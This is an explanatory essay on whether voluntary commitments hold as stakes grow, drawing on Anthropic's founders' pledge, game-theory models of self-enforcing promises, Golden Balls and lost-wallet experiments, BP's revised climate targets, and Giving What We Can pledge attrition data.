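# Do voluntary commitments hold when the financial stakes suddenly grow?

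## What makes a voluntary commitment hold or fail

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required at the time. People pledge a share of their income to charity, companies publish limits on what they will sell, and founders of nonprofits declare that their work will never be about profit. Many of these promises cost very little to keep at first, but become harder to keep when the thing promised turns out to be worth far more.

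Before Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, listed on the stock market in November 2026, its seven cofounders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. At the last price private investors had paid, the pledged shares were worth almost $80 billion (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Within a month the company sold shares to the public at $83 each, which made the pledged shares worth $112 billion. Yet *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Pledging most of a young company's shares costs the founders almost nothing while the shares may still end up worthless, but keeping the pledge after a listing means giving up a fortune.

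### Four outcomes

In an invented case, a software firm makes $1 million a year in profit and promises the local schools a tenth of its profits permanently, which is $100,000 a year at first. Years later the firm makes $1 billion a year, and the promised tenth is $100 million.

If the firm pays the $100 million, it has *kept* the promise as written. If it announces in March, before that year's payment is due, that the schools will get 1 percent from now on, it has *revised* the promise, because it changed it openly before it became binding. If the firm stops paying, removes the pledge from its website and never mentions it again, the promise has *lapsed*. If the firm pays nothing while the pledge is still on its website, it has *broken* the promise, because the promise is still in force.

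People rarely argue for long over the other three once the facts are out, but they keep arguing about revision. The firm can point out that it gave notice, and that 1 percent of its new profits is $10 million, a hundred times what the schools got at the start. The schools can answer that the firm promised a tenth, and that a tenth mattered little until the profits were large. Both are right about the facts, but they disagree about whether the original promise included a right to revise it.

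Timing can make it harder to tell a revision from a violation. Some promises bind only when a condition is met, such as a promise to halt a product if a test shows a certain danger. If the company loosens the test a week before running it, it has violated nothing in force, so the change is a revision by the definition above, even though it may be exactly what the promise was meant to prevent. Some policies include an escape clause that lets a company relax its commitment if competitors do not match it. A company that follows the clause's terms when invoking it has kept its promise as written, even if the result is disappointing, but adding such a clause later is a revision.

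### How tightly a promise binds

Promises also differ in what it takes to get out of them. *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, a work of economic theory, divides an agreement into two parts. The external part sets out how an outside enforcer, typically a court, should step in. The internal part sets out how the parties have agreed to act themselves. A statement of intent has only an internal part, and promises further down the table are increasingly external.

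| Form of promise | How the promiser gets out | Who can object with force |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | Changes its mind | Nobody |
| Published policy | Publishes a new version | Nobody directly, though staff, customers and the press may react |
| Contract or irrevocable gift | Contract: gets the other party's consent or pays damages. Gift: no way back | The other party or the recipient |
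| Charter or trust | Follows the amendment procedure in the founding documents | Shareholders, trustees or public officials, depending on the form |
| Law | Persuades a legislature to change it | The state |

This order is approximate, because an irrevocable gift can be harder to undo than a charter that a friendly majority of shareholders can amend, and a vague law may constrain less than a precise contract. Four of the forms that recur in disputes over money and mission need more detail.

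A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy saying which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each one triggers. Unless a law or a contract backs it, the company can rewrite it, so it belongs in the second row of the table, even though it is usually long and detailed like a contract.

A donor-advised fund is a charitable account at a larger charity, called the sponsoring organisation. According to the IRS, the US tax agency, the sponsor has legal control of the money once the donor has paid it in, and the donor can only advise on investments and grants. The donor therefore cannot take the money back. But the commitment barely constrains when the money is granted, because such funds have no annual payout requirement, as Canelakes notes, and the money can sit there for years.

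A US charity must permanently dedicate its assets to an exempt purpose, such as charity or education. According to the IRS's *Organizational test*, its founding documents should commit its assets to such a purpose if it dissolves. Founders who later regret choosing the nonprofit form therefore cannot simply divide the assets among themselves.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that must by law balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. In Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate, the *Public Benefit Corporations* statute also requires directors to weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The public cannot enforce this duty. Directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, and only shareholders can sue over the balance. To sue, they need 2 percent of the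 shares or, in a listed company, a stake worth $2 million if that is less. Directors satisfy their duties if a decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it.

A Delaware court first ruled on these duties on 29 July 2026. The case concerned a private PBC that needed capital and raised it from two existing investors, whose stake would grow from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent once their debt converted into shares (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*). Other shareholders sued, arguing among other things that the directors' committee had not properly checked the market for a better deal. When an ordinary company sells control, its directors must seek the best value for shareholders, but the court held that directors of a PBC must balance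 that value against other interests. It dismissed the claims because the complaint had not adequately challenged the committee's decision as uninformed or self-interested.

That latitude gives a board good legal protection if it honours an expensive promise, and much the same protection if it favours the investors. A company can also give up its PBC status. Since 2020 Delaware has no longer required a supermajority of stockholders to convert a company into or out of that status, as the law firm Cooley points out in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

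### When a promise enforces itself

Most of the promises at issue fall in the first two rows of the table, so no court will enforce them. Economists have a standard account of why such promises often hold anyway. Halac (2012) calls an agreement self-enforcing if the parties would rather honour its terms and continue the relationship than renege and end it. The value of the relationship therefore limits what each side can credibly promise.

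The simplest version fits in one line. Let g be the one-time gain from breaking the promise. Let v be what the promiser gets, in each later period, from still being trusted: the difference between life with a good name and life without one. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the promiser gives to the next period compared with this one. Trust in the next period is then worth δv today, trust in the period after that δ²v, and so on without end. The series adds up to δ/(1−δ) times v, so the promise holds if

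g < δ/(1−δ) × v.

With δ = 0.9, the fraction is 9. If v is, say, $2 million a year, staying trusted is worth $18 million, so a gain of $10 million does not break the promise but a gain of $50 million does. The temptation to renege depends on how g compares with the right-hand side, and therefore on patience as well as money. At δ = 0.8, the fraction drops to 4, staying trusted is worth $8 million, and a gain of $10 million is enough to break the promise.

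The example assumes that v stays the same when the gain rises from 10 to 50. That assumption is often wrong, so the example doesn't prove that everyone has a price. A company whose business grows fivefold may also have five times as much to lose if customers, staff and regulators stop trusting it. In that case v rises to 10, trust is worth 90, and a gain of 50 is no more likely to break the commitment than a gain of 10 was before.

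Expected growth in v can also make the promise hold, even if v is still small today. If v starts at 2 and rises by 8 percent every period, the future is worth about 69, so the gain of 50 no longer breaks the promise. With growth of 5 percent, the future is worth about 34 and the promise fails. If v instead shrinks by 10 percent each period, the future is worth only about 8.5, and even the original gain of 10 is enough to break the promise.

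The effect of larger stakes on a commitment depends on which stakes grew. For a founder who plans to sell her shares and retire, g rises with the share price, but her need for strangers' trust may not rise at all. For a company that expects to sell to hospitals and governments for decades, the need for trust may grow too.

### Booms and what comes after them

Economists first worked this out for unspoken agreements among rival firms to keep prices high, which, like voluntary commitments, no court enforces. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984), the working paper behind a well-known 1986 article, examines what happens to such an agreement when demand jumps.

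In the main version of the model, several identical firms set prices each period after seeing how strong demand is. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for that period. With N firms, it earns N times its normal share of the profit, so it gains N−1 times that share by cheating, and this gain rises with demand. The firms punish cheating by pricing at cost from then on, which leaves them all with no profit. Demand in each period is an independent draw, so a boom today doesn't change expected future demand, and the punishment is just as large in a boom as in a slump. Above some level of demand, the gain from cheating therefore exceeds the loss from punishment.

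Suppose there are three firms, and losing future cooperation would cost each of them 18. In an ordinary period each earns 2 and could gain another 4 by cheating, so nobody does. In a rare boom each could earn 12, but the gain from cheating would be 24. Anticipating this, the firms lower the agreed price until each earns only 9. That reduces the gain from cheating to 18, the most that the threat of losing future cooperation can deter.

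The odd thing about this result is that nobody ever cheats. The firms relax the agreement in advance, by just enough to keep it from collapsing, and the punishment never has to happen. In the terms used above, the record would show revisions and no breaches, with the revisions falling exactly where the temptation was greatest. An absence of broken promises is therefore weak evidence that promises withstand money. (If the firms can choose only between the full monopoly price and open competition, they drop to competition whenever demand is high, and the change is much harder to miss.)

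*The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (Haltiwanger and Harrington, 1991) changes one assumption by letting firms' expectations about future demand move with the cycle. The gain from cheating is still greatest in a boom, but firms find it hardest to cooperate in recessions, because a price war then costs them little in forgone profit. At the same level of demand, prices are lower when demand is falling than when it is rising. Expected growth makes the agreement easier to keep, as in the example with 8 percent.

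*Collusion Over the Business Cycle* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1997) fits the two results into one model, where demand switches between fast and slow growth. The highest prices that colluding firms can sustain tend to rise in booms if fast growth tends to follow fast growth, and tend to fall in booms if growth tends to reverse. The effect of a boom therefore depends on whether firms expect it to last.

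The evidence from real cartels does not clearly favor either account. Rotemberg and Saloner challenged a folk belief among economists that price wars happen in recessions. They pointed to price wars among American railroads in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s, which broke out when demand was high, and to cement prices, which moved against the business cycle. But Haltiwanger and Harrington's model also produces prices that move against the cycle for a range of discount factors, so the cement prices fit both accounts.

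Pledges also differ from cartels in how likely a defector is to be punished. A cartel member who cheats has a few rivals who notice at once and have every reason to retaliate, whereas a donor who stops giving faces a scattered public, most of whom never knew about the pledge, and the people who lose most may have no way to retaliate. For many public promises, v is therefore probably smaller than the promiser's fame suggests. It is also hard to observe. Halac's article is about parties who do not fully know what their relationship is worth, and outsiders judging a pledge usually know even less.

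### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes one promiser who lives with the consequences, but in organisations directors leave, founders sell, and a single financing can hand control to investors who had been minority shareholders, as in the Delaware case. A lower δ captures part of this. A manager who weighs next year at 0.9 but has a one-in-ten chance of being gone by then acts as if δ were 0.81, and at that weight a v of 2 is worth about 8.5, less than the gain of 10 from breaking the promise. But δ does not account for a successor who never made the promise, may think it was foolish, and was perhaps appointed by people who thought so too. The organisation can therefore abandon the promise without any individual going back on their word.

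The formula also leaves out the possibility that the promiser believes breaking the promise is right. In the formula, the promiser knows that breaking it is a betrayal and considers only whether they would gain. People who run organisations with a mission often reason differently. They made the promise as a means to some end, and they may come to think that breaking it now serves that end better. A charity that swore off corporate money may decide that the money would feed more children. An AI developer that promised to hold back a risky system may decide that a less careful rival will release one anyway, and that it should keep competing because it is the more careful company. A larger v does little to stop someone who thinks this way, since they expect reasonable people to keep trusting them once they hear the reasons.

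Such beliefs, even when sincere, may be correct or just convenient. Outsiders can hardly tell which, and the people who hold them may not be able to either.

### Whether money was the cause

No case study can fully isolate the effect of money on a commitment, because other circumstances seldom stay the same. A company whose value goes up a hundredfold usually also has new competitors, regulators and technology, and many more employees than when it made its promises. If it then revises one, the order of events alone doesn't show how much the money contributed.

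Comparing similar organisations helps somewhat in judging whether money led a company to revise a promise. Money is a more likely explanation if organisations in the same changed circumstances, but without the payoff, kept the same promise, and a less likely one if they revised it too. The pattern of revisions is also evidence. A company that has learned something should sometimes tighten a promise or replace it with a different one at similar cost, so a series of revisions that drop only the expensive parts is suspicious. Internal documents disclosed in a lawsuit can be better evidence than either.

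The same caution applies to kept promises. A company that gives up a gain of 50 to keep a promise may be acting on conscience, or it may have calculated that its reputation is worth 90.

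## Experiments with large prizes, and oil companies' climate targets after 2022

When a company's value rises a hundredfold, much else about it changes too. But in a few settings, the amount of money varies by chance or by a researcher's choice, while the rest of the situation stays roughly the same. One was the British game show *Golden Balls*, which aired from June 2007 to December 2009.

### Split or steal

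At the end of each episode, two contestants who had first met on the show played for one jackpot. Each secretly picked a ball marked "split" or "steal". If both split, they shared the money equally. If only one stole, that player took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. Stealing therefore never paid a player less than splitting, and it paid twice as much if the other player split. Before choosing, the two talked briefly and could promise each other anything, but the rules did not require them to keep their promises.

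The jackpot depended mostly on luck. Contestants randomly drew balls containing cash amounts, and each "killer" ball divided the running total by ten. Similar pairs of people could end up playing for £2.85 or £100,150, almost five years of median British earnings.

Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, analysed the choices of 574 finalists in 287 episodes. The average jackpot was £13,416, though half of the pairs played for £4,300 or less. Overall, 53 percent chose to split. The rate was 73 percent for jackpots of up to £500 and fell to about 45 percent as the money grew, but above £1,500 the data were consistent with no further decline. Only 38 players faced a jackpot above £50,000, so the study could easily have missed a modest further drop at the largest jackpots.

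It looks as if about half the players would steal once the money seemed serious, while most of the others would not steal for any sum the show could offer. If every player would steal for a large enough sum, and that sum varied widely between players, the cooperation rate should have kept falling as the jackpots grew.

Whether a jackpot seemed like serious money depended on what the players could have won. Before the final draw, the host announced the largest jackpot still possible. In the early episodes, with the actual jackpot held constant, doubling that figure made a typical young contestant over 12 percentage points more likely to split. Van den Assem and colleagues call this the "big peanuts" effect, because a few hundred pounds seems trivial to someone who might have been playing for tens of thousands. The effect faded in later episodes, probably because contestants had watched the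 show and knew what sums to expect. If the same is true of people who make public pledges, their temptation to break them depends partly on what sums they have come to regard as normal.

About half of the finalists explicitly promised to split, and they were 31 percentage points more likely to split than the rest. No other characteristic the researchers measured predicted the choice as well. People who already intend to split may be readier to say so, however, so this result doesn't show that promising made anyone more honest. *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* offers some evidence for this explanation. In its trust game, people who made promises were more trustworthy than people who didn't, but average trustworthiness did not fall when the experimenters restricted the messages so that nobody could promise.

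### Which promises predicted behaviour

In *Ambiguity in Social Dilemmas*, Turmunkh (2017) went back to the recordings with van den Assem and van Dolder to see whether the wording mattered. They sorted the statements of 564 finalists by whether the speaker said outright what she would do and whether she made it depend on the other player.

| Type of statement | Example | Share who then split |
|---|---|---|
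| Explicit, unconditional | "I will split" | 66% |
| Implicit, unconditional | "I came here to split" | 58% |
| Explicit, conditional | "I will split if you split" | 59% |
| Implicit, conditional | "I want us to split" | 48% |
| None of these | Small talk, questions, pleas | 32% |

Many contestants said several of these things, so the first four groups overlap. After the researchers accounted for that and for traits such as age and gender, contestants who said "I will split" were 22 percentage points more likely to split, and those who gave unconditional hints were 12 points more likely. Conditional statements had no detectable predictive value, and repeating a statement did not improve the prediction.

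Their explanation is that most people dislike lying, so those who plan to steal prefer words they can later defend as true. A player who said "I will split if you split" and then stole can say she expected the other player to steal, an excuse that isn't available to a player who said "I will split". The later journal article, *Malleable Lies* (2019), reaches the same conclusion.

An escape clause in a corporate policy has the same form as "I will split if you split". The evidence on such statements is thin, however, because only 39 finalists made one. A third of the players who said "I will split" without a condition still stole. A company may also have an honest reason for the condition, since holding back alone can achieve little if competitors carry on.

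Whether a promise predicts cooperation also depends on who brings it up. *Promises and cooperation* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2010) found that 40 percent of players on a similar Dutch show volunteered a promise to cooperate, and that these players were 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate than players who did not. Promises made at the host's request did not predict cooperation. Companies sometimes sign pledges because a government or a campaign group has asked them to, and those pledges may be similarly uninformative.

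Neither show reproduces the situation of a founder who makes a promise before their shares soar. Finalists on *Golden Balls* already knew the jackpot when they made their promises. The published analyses also estimate the effects of promises and jackpot size separately, without testing whether promises predict cooperation less well when the jackpot is larger.

### Lost wallets

A much larger experiment found that people became more honest as the money increased. For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had assistants hand in 17,303 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels, post offices, museums, police stations and similar places in 355 cities across 40 countries. The assistant told an employee at the counter that he had found the wallet in the street, said he was in a hurry, and left. Each wallet was a transparent case with a key, a grocery list and business cards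 showing the owner's email address. Some held no money and others held the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers recorded whether the employee wrote to the owner within 100 days.

Employees reported 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with money. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15. The rate in those three countries was 46 percent with no money, 61 percent with the smaller sum and 72 percent with $94.15.

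In a survey of 299 people, 18 percent correctly predicted that reporting in the United States would rise with the money. On average, respondents predicted a fall from 73 percent to 55 percent. Of 279 leading academic economists, 29 percent correctly predicted a rise. On average, the economists predicted almost no change between no money and $13.45, and a slight fall at $94.15.

Cohn and colleagues tested several self-interested explanations for the pattern. Security cameras and witnesses made no meaningful difference, which is evidence against fear of punishment. When the researchers collected some of the wallets, more than 98 percent of the money was still inside, so people were not keeping the cash after reporting a wallet. Survey respondents did not expect a bigger reward for returning a bigger sum.

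The researchers suggest that people care somewhat about the owner and also about how they see themselves. In the three countries where the larger sum was tested, a wallet with a key, which is useless to anyone but the owner, was 9 percentage points more likely to be returned than one without. Respondents in those countries also said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held, while the key made no reliable difference to that feeling. A larger sum therefore increases both the gain from keeping the wallet and the feeling of being a thief, and over this range the feeling apparently had the stronger effect.

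However, the experiment tested only a narrow range of amounts, up to $94, so it doesn't show what people would do with $94,000. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, also suggests that the employees may have been following the example of the person who handed them the wallet, who had apparently just chosen to be honest.

The two studies are easier to reconcile if people's behavior depends on what they call the act. People recognize keeping a stranger's wallet as theft, but players who took the jackpot on *Golden Balls* could tell themselves that they were just playing well, because the rules allowed it, even though the ball was labelled "steal". If this explanation is right, larger stakes should discourage people from openly breaking an unambiguous promise, but do much less to stop them from revising it, reinterpreting it or letting it lapse.

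### From strangers to organisations

The self-enforcement condition implies that a promise between strangers who will never meet again should be nearly worthless, because no future relationship depends on it. Players on a television show have a reputation to protect, but the wallet recipients had almost none at stake with the owner, and most of them still returned the larger sums. Some people evidently behave honestly without being rewarded for it later, which is relevant to a founder deciding what to do with her own shares.

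Company directors probably feel less like thieves when they weaken a public commitment, although neither experiment tested this. The wallet recipients worked for organisations, but each could decide alone and would have kept the money personally. When a board weakens a commitment, the gain goes largely to shareholders, and directors can regard taking it as their duty. They also share the decision with colleagues and advisers, have months to find good reasons for it, and may not have made the promise themselves. However, a company that expects to exist for decades has far more future business to protect than a game-show contestant.

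### BP's windfall

Energy prices rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, which raised the value of every barrel that oil companies had promised not to produce. BP's promise was unusually costly. In 2020, under chief executive Bernard Looney, the company had planned to cut its oil and gas output by 40 percent between 2019 and 2030.

According to Argus Media's *BP doubles profit, increases oil and gas output target* (2023), BP announced in February 2023 that its underlying profit had risen from $12.8 billion in 2021 to $27.7 billion in 2022, and on the same day raised its 2030 output target from 1.5 million to 2 million barrels of oil equivalent a day. This reduced its planned cut in output from 40 percent to 25 percent. City A.M.'s *BP scales back climate ambitions* reports that BP also lowered its 2030 target for cutting emissions from 35 to 40 percent to 20 to 30 percent.

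BP's official accounts for the same year show a loss of $2.5 billion for shareholders, compared with a profit of $7.6 billion in 2021 (BP, 2023). The main reason was BP's exit from Russia, where it gave up a 19.75 percent stake in the oil company Rosneft at a cost of $24 billion (Fortune, 2023). The underlying figure is the better measure of the windfall because it leaves out that write-off and shows what BP's continuing business earned at the new prices.

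Two years later BP gave up the planned cut altogether. Its new production target for 2030 was 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels a day, compared with 2.36 million in 2024 (Reuters, 2025). It raised annual spending on oil and gas to $10 billion and cut planned spending on renewable energy by more than $5 billion a year.

| Date of plan | Target for oil and gas output in 2030 | BP's latest annual result |
|---|---|---|
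| 2020 | 1.5 million barrels a day | Before the price surge |
| February 2023 | 2 million | $27.7 billion underlying profit, $2.5 billion official loss |
| February 2025 | 2.3 to 2.5 million | $381 million official profit |

BP openly announced both revisions to its targets years before 2030. The middle of the 2025 target range is 60 percent above the output BP had planned in 2020. Anyone who relied on the original promise therefore lost nearly all of it, even though BP never missed a deadline.

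Shell, which earned nearly $40 billion in 2022 according to the BBC's *BP scales back climate targets as profits hit record*, also weakened its climate targets. In March 2024 it changed its 2030 target for cutting the carbon intensity of the energy it sells (emissions per unit of energy) from 20 percent to a range of 15 to 20 percent, and dropped its target of a 45 percent cut by 2035. Shell said it made the changes because it expected to sell less electricity than planned and because the pace of the energy transition was uncertain.

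### Was it the money?

Looney's explanation in 2023 was energy security. He said that BP was "helping provide the energy the world needs", and there was a real shortage after Russia's invasion. S&P Global's *BP to spend up to $16 bil more by 2030* (2023) reports that BP planned to spend up to $8 billion more on oil and gas, preferring projects that could start producing quickly, and up to $8 billion more on its "transition growth" businesses, so it was not simply moving money from clean energy to oil at that point.

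But a shortage in 2022 is a better reason for pumping more oil in 2023 than for raising a target for 2030. In the same update, BP raised its assumptions about oil and gas prices in 2030, so it now expected each barrel it gave up to be worth more. The new target was half a million barrels a day higher than the old one, or about 180 million a year. For every $10 of extra profit BP expected per barrel, keeping the old target would have cost it another $1.8 billion a year. The extra profit very likely played some part in the decision, though a company that sincerely believed in energy security would have made the same change.

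The windfall can't explain the second revision, because BP's profit after tax fell by 97 percent in 2024, from $15.2 billion to $381 million, according to TerraDaily. BP's shares had done worse than those of Shell and Exxon, and the activist investor Elliott Investment Management had built a 5 percent stake. Murray Auchincloss, who had replaced Looney, told investors that BP had gone "too far, too fast" into the energy transition, Riviera reported. A year earlier, when presenting the 2023 results, he had said that BP's destination "remains unchanged" (S&P Global, 2024).

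Money was plainly a motive in 2025, since BP titled its announcement *Growing shareholder value* (2025) and gave higher cash flow and returns as the aim, but the pressure came from too little profit. In the terms of the self-enforcement condition, the price surge had raised the one-time gain from abandoning the target, while the slump and the activist investor made BP's managers less able to wait for whatever a good climate reputation might earn them in the 2030s. Economic conditions for clean energy had also worsened, as Auchincloss argued, and we can't tell from BP's case alone how much of the change those conditions would have caused without Elliott.

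BP abandoned the target that limited its sales, but it only slightly loosened its target for emissions from its own operations. It had aimed to halve those emissions by 2030, and in 2025 it changed the goal to a cut of 45 to 50 percent, as Argus Media and *BP announces strategic reset to boost cash flow and shareholder value* report. A company can reduce such emissions, for example by fixing gas leaks, while selling as much oil as before.

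### Targets that nobody was watching

Many companies drop climate targets without any windfall. Lu (2025), in *Nature Climate Change*, followed 1,041 firms with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Of these, 88 firms (about 8 percent, though the abstract gives 9) missed their targets, and 320 (31 percent) had targets that disappeared. The remaining 633 (61 percent) fell into neither group.

Finnair, Finland's national airline, was one of the firms whose targets disappeared. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that when 2020 arrived, Finnair's financial statements did not mention the old target. The airline had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

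Targets that disappeared outnumbered acknowledged failures by more than three to one. Some of them count as revisions, because the firm had announced a later date, but many lapsed. BP could hardly have let its target lapse quietly, because investors, campaigners and the financial press were all following its output plans. For a less prominent firm, saying nothing seems easier than acknowledging failure.

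Firms also faced few consequences for admitting failure. The media covered only three of the 88 firms that missed their targets, and Lu found no significant share price reaction and no change in the tone of media coverage or in the firms' environmental scores. If firms expect this, even a modest gain may be enough to make them drop a target.

These figures make BP's first revision look less unusual. Almost four in ten targets in the study failed or disappeared even though no windfall had set those firms apart, so a company that weakens a target after a windfall might have done so anyway. The comparison is loose because most of these firms had promised to cut emissions rather than sales of their main product. Some may also have met their targets only because the pandemic shut down much of the economy in 2020.

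Among targets that are not yet due, Net Zero Climate's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* found that rollbacks "remain the exception" despite political pushback, and that the number of net-zero targets was still growing. Most of those targets are decades away, and a firm can easily keep a distant target on its website. Targets with nearer deadlines look less secure. Tonello (2026), in *Emission Impossible*, reports that 84 percent of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, disclosed a climate target in 2025, and warns that many of these targets are at risk.

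## The Giving What We Can pledge: who keeps giving 10%

Individuals who promise money to charity attract even less scrutiny than an airline that drops a climate target, and most leave no record of what they later gave. Members of Giving What We Can are a partial exception, because the organisation asks them about their giving every year. It belongs to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Since 2009 the organisation has invited people to pledge at least 10 percent of their income to the charities they consider most effective. Giving What We Can's *The 10% Pledge* listed 11,153 pledgers in August 2026.

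Pledgers promise to give a tenth of what they earn "for the rest of my life or until the day I retire". The promise isn't legally binding and depends only on the pledger's conscience, according to Giving What We Can's *Pledge to give*. The organisation's *How permanent is a giving pledge?* compares it to marriage but says members can simply revoke it. Each year the organisation asks them to record their income and donations on an online dashboard, though its *How do you keep track of whether I follow through* describes this as optional. The organisation defines the promise as a tenth of lifetime income, so someone who gives nothing one year can make up for it later without breaking it.

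Most pledgers sign before they have much to give. Among those who signed between 2013 and 2018, the median age was 24 or 25 each year, according to Giving What We Can's published data. A tenth of a graduate's first salary is a few thousand dollars, and the sum usually grows over the next twenty years.

### Early counts

An early review by the organisation covered 386 members who had joined before 2014. Of these, 157 (40.7 percent) were known to have kept the pledge and 43 were known not to have. The other 186 had not sent in their figures. Yet the organisation estimated at the time that it lost fewer than 5 percent of its members a year. That estimate did not count members as lost merely because they had not reported their giving. It treated them as silent only if they had gone two years without recording a gift or answering an email, had not joined the members' Facebook group, and were not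 personally known to any staff member.

A survey of effective altruists soon made the 5 percent figure look too optimistic. Wildeford (2019), in *EA Survey 2018 Series*, calculated the share of self-declared pledgers who had given at least a tenth of their income, leaving out students and people who earned $10,000 or less. It was 62 percent for 2015, 54 percent for 2016 and 52 percent for 2017.

Some of the others may still have kept their pledge. Donors sometimes combine two years' gifts into one, and when Wildeford averaged 2015 and 2016, the share rose to 69 percent. Because the British tax year starts in April, a British pledger who gives exactly a tenth in each tax year may also appear to give 8 percent in one calendar year and 13 percent in the next. But among 253 people who had pledged before 2017, about 22 percent gave no more than 5 percent of their income that year, and timing is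 unlikely to explain so large a gap. Few of those who fell short had forgotten which pledge they took. Of the 59 who gave their names, 48 were on the organisation's list of members.

Excluding students, pledgers who gave less than 10 percent of their income still gave 4.5 percent on average, compared with 2.4 percent among non-members who gave less than 10 percent.

The survey probably made pledgers look more faithful than they were, because most people who had drifted away from effective altruism did not take it. Wildeford mentions a very preliminary estimate that about 40 percent of people leave the movement within five years, and warns that the figure can change dramatically with the method. People can leave the movement and keep donating, so the estimate doesn't measure broken pledges, but it suggests that the survey missed many former enthusiasts. Their absence may also explain why people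 who had pledged longer ago seemed somewhat more likely to give a tenth, even though the organisation's own records show participation falling with time.

### Thirty percent after five years

Those records became much more informative once the organisation had followed each group of pledgers for enough years. Its evaluation for 2020 to 2022 reported how many people from each starting year were still recording donations, and the share seemed to level off near 30 percent. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) again put the share at about 30 percent five years after the pledge.

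If pledgers dropped out at a constant rate and 30 percent were left after five years, about 21 percent of the remaining pledgers would have dropped out each year (0.786⁵ ≈ 0.30). The table below compares that rate with the combined yearly figures Giving What We Can published for 3,642 people who pledged between 2013 and 2018.

| Full years since pledging | Pledgers who recorded any gift | Share of all 3,642 | Share at a constant 21% loss |
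|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the first year) | 1,839 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 1,349 | 37% | 79% |
| 2 | 1,252 | 34% | 62% |
| 3 | 1,183 | 32% | 49% |
| 4 | 1,098 | 30% | 38% |
| 5 | 1,026 | 28% | 30% |

The two columns end at nearly the same value but change very differently along the way. Half of the pledgers recorded no donations in their first year. The number recording donations fell by 27 percent the next year, then by only 5 to 8 percent a year. So the typical pledger who doesn't keep giving either never started or stopped almost at once, and someone still giving after two years will probably still be giving after five.

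Of 370 people who pledged between 2009 and 2013, 124 (34 percent) recorded a gift ten years later. If 21 percent of pledgers had dropped out every year, only 9 percent would have remained by then. These early members may have been unusually committed, since pledging originally required mailing a paper form.

Giving What We Can fitted a curve to the records of everyone who pledged from 2013 onward. If t is the number of full years since the pledge, the percentage recording a gift is

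27.8 + 31.6 × 0.52^t.

The first term is the share of pledgers who never stop giving. The second is a group that starts at 31.6 percent of pledgers and loses 48 percent of its members each year, so it is almost gone by the fifth year. But the first term already looks too high. Among people who pledged in 2018, 23.5 percent recorded a gift five years later, and among those who pledged in 2017, 25.7 percent did so after six years. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, published in June 2026, confirms that attrition is faster than the organisation had previously estimated.

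Of the 3,720 people who pledged between 2013 and 2018, at most 78 (about 2%) had formally ended their pledge. If people who stopped recording gifts also stopped giving, most abandoned pledges count as lapsed under the four outcomes, like the corporate climate targets that disappeared without an announcement.

### What silence means

Many committed donors find the dashboard a nuisance, and several have said publicly that they give their 10 percent every year without reporting it. On the other hand, the measure counts any recorded gift, so someone who records $20 counts as participating. The 28 percent could therefore be too low or too high as an estimate of the share of pledgers who keep the pledge.

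Whitfield surveyed pledgers who had recorded nothing in 2023 to try to find out whether they had given anyway. Only about 10 percent answered, compared with 37 percent of the other pledgers in the survey. Of the 48 who answered, 20 said they had given nothing to highly effective charities that year, so 28 had given something. The average unrecorded gift in this group was $4,500. If that average held for all 5,300 or so pledgers without a recorded gift, the organisation's records would have been missing almost $25 million, which Whitfield found implausible.

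He suspected that people who had given were more willing to answer, so the organisation contacted 50 of those who had not replied, by email and sometimes through LinkedIn. Six reported an amount, which was zero in every case. Two more said they had donated but did not state a usable amount.

Six answers is a very small sample, and even if it were random, up to 46 percent of the silent group could have been donors. Whitfield thinks the true share is much closer to zero, because donors would have been more willing to reply. About 65 percent of pledgers recorded nothing in 2023. If, as he calculates, only about 5 percent of those gave, around 40 percent of all pledgers gave to highly effective charities that year. If the first 48 answers were typical, the share would be 73 percent. The low response rate among non-recorders makes the lower figure more believable, though it leaves out gifts to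 charities that the organisation does not rate as highly effective.

Most people who answered the follow-up said they meant to give in future or had lacked the income. Because the pledge covers lifetime income, they may still keep it, and nobody will know whether they have until they retire.

The uncertainty has caused a dispute about how Giving What We Can describes itself. Commenting on the organisation's summary of the evaluation, Vasco Grilo objected that its website presented 9,840 "lifetime members" as a giving community, when about a third of pledgers had never reported a donation by early 2023. Whitfield replied that the number counted people who had pledged, that nobody had to report donations, and that many of the most engaged pledgers didn't. That defence is fair for a count of signatures, but it is harder to apply to the pledge page of August 2026, where Giving What We Can invites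 visitors to join 11,153 people "who are living up to their values".

### Fewer donors, similar sums

For years, falling participation hardly reduced the total amount pledgers gave. For example, of the 900 people who pledged in 2017, 418 recorded gifts in their first year, averaging $5,580 in 2024 dollars. Six years later only 231 did, but the average gift had risen to $10,350. Average giving across all 900 therefore rose slightly, from $2,590 to $2,660, according to Giving What We Can's figures.

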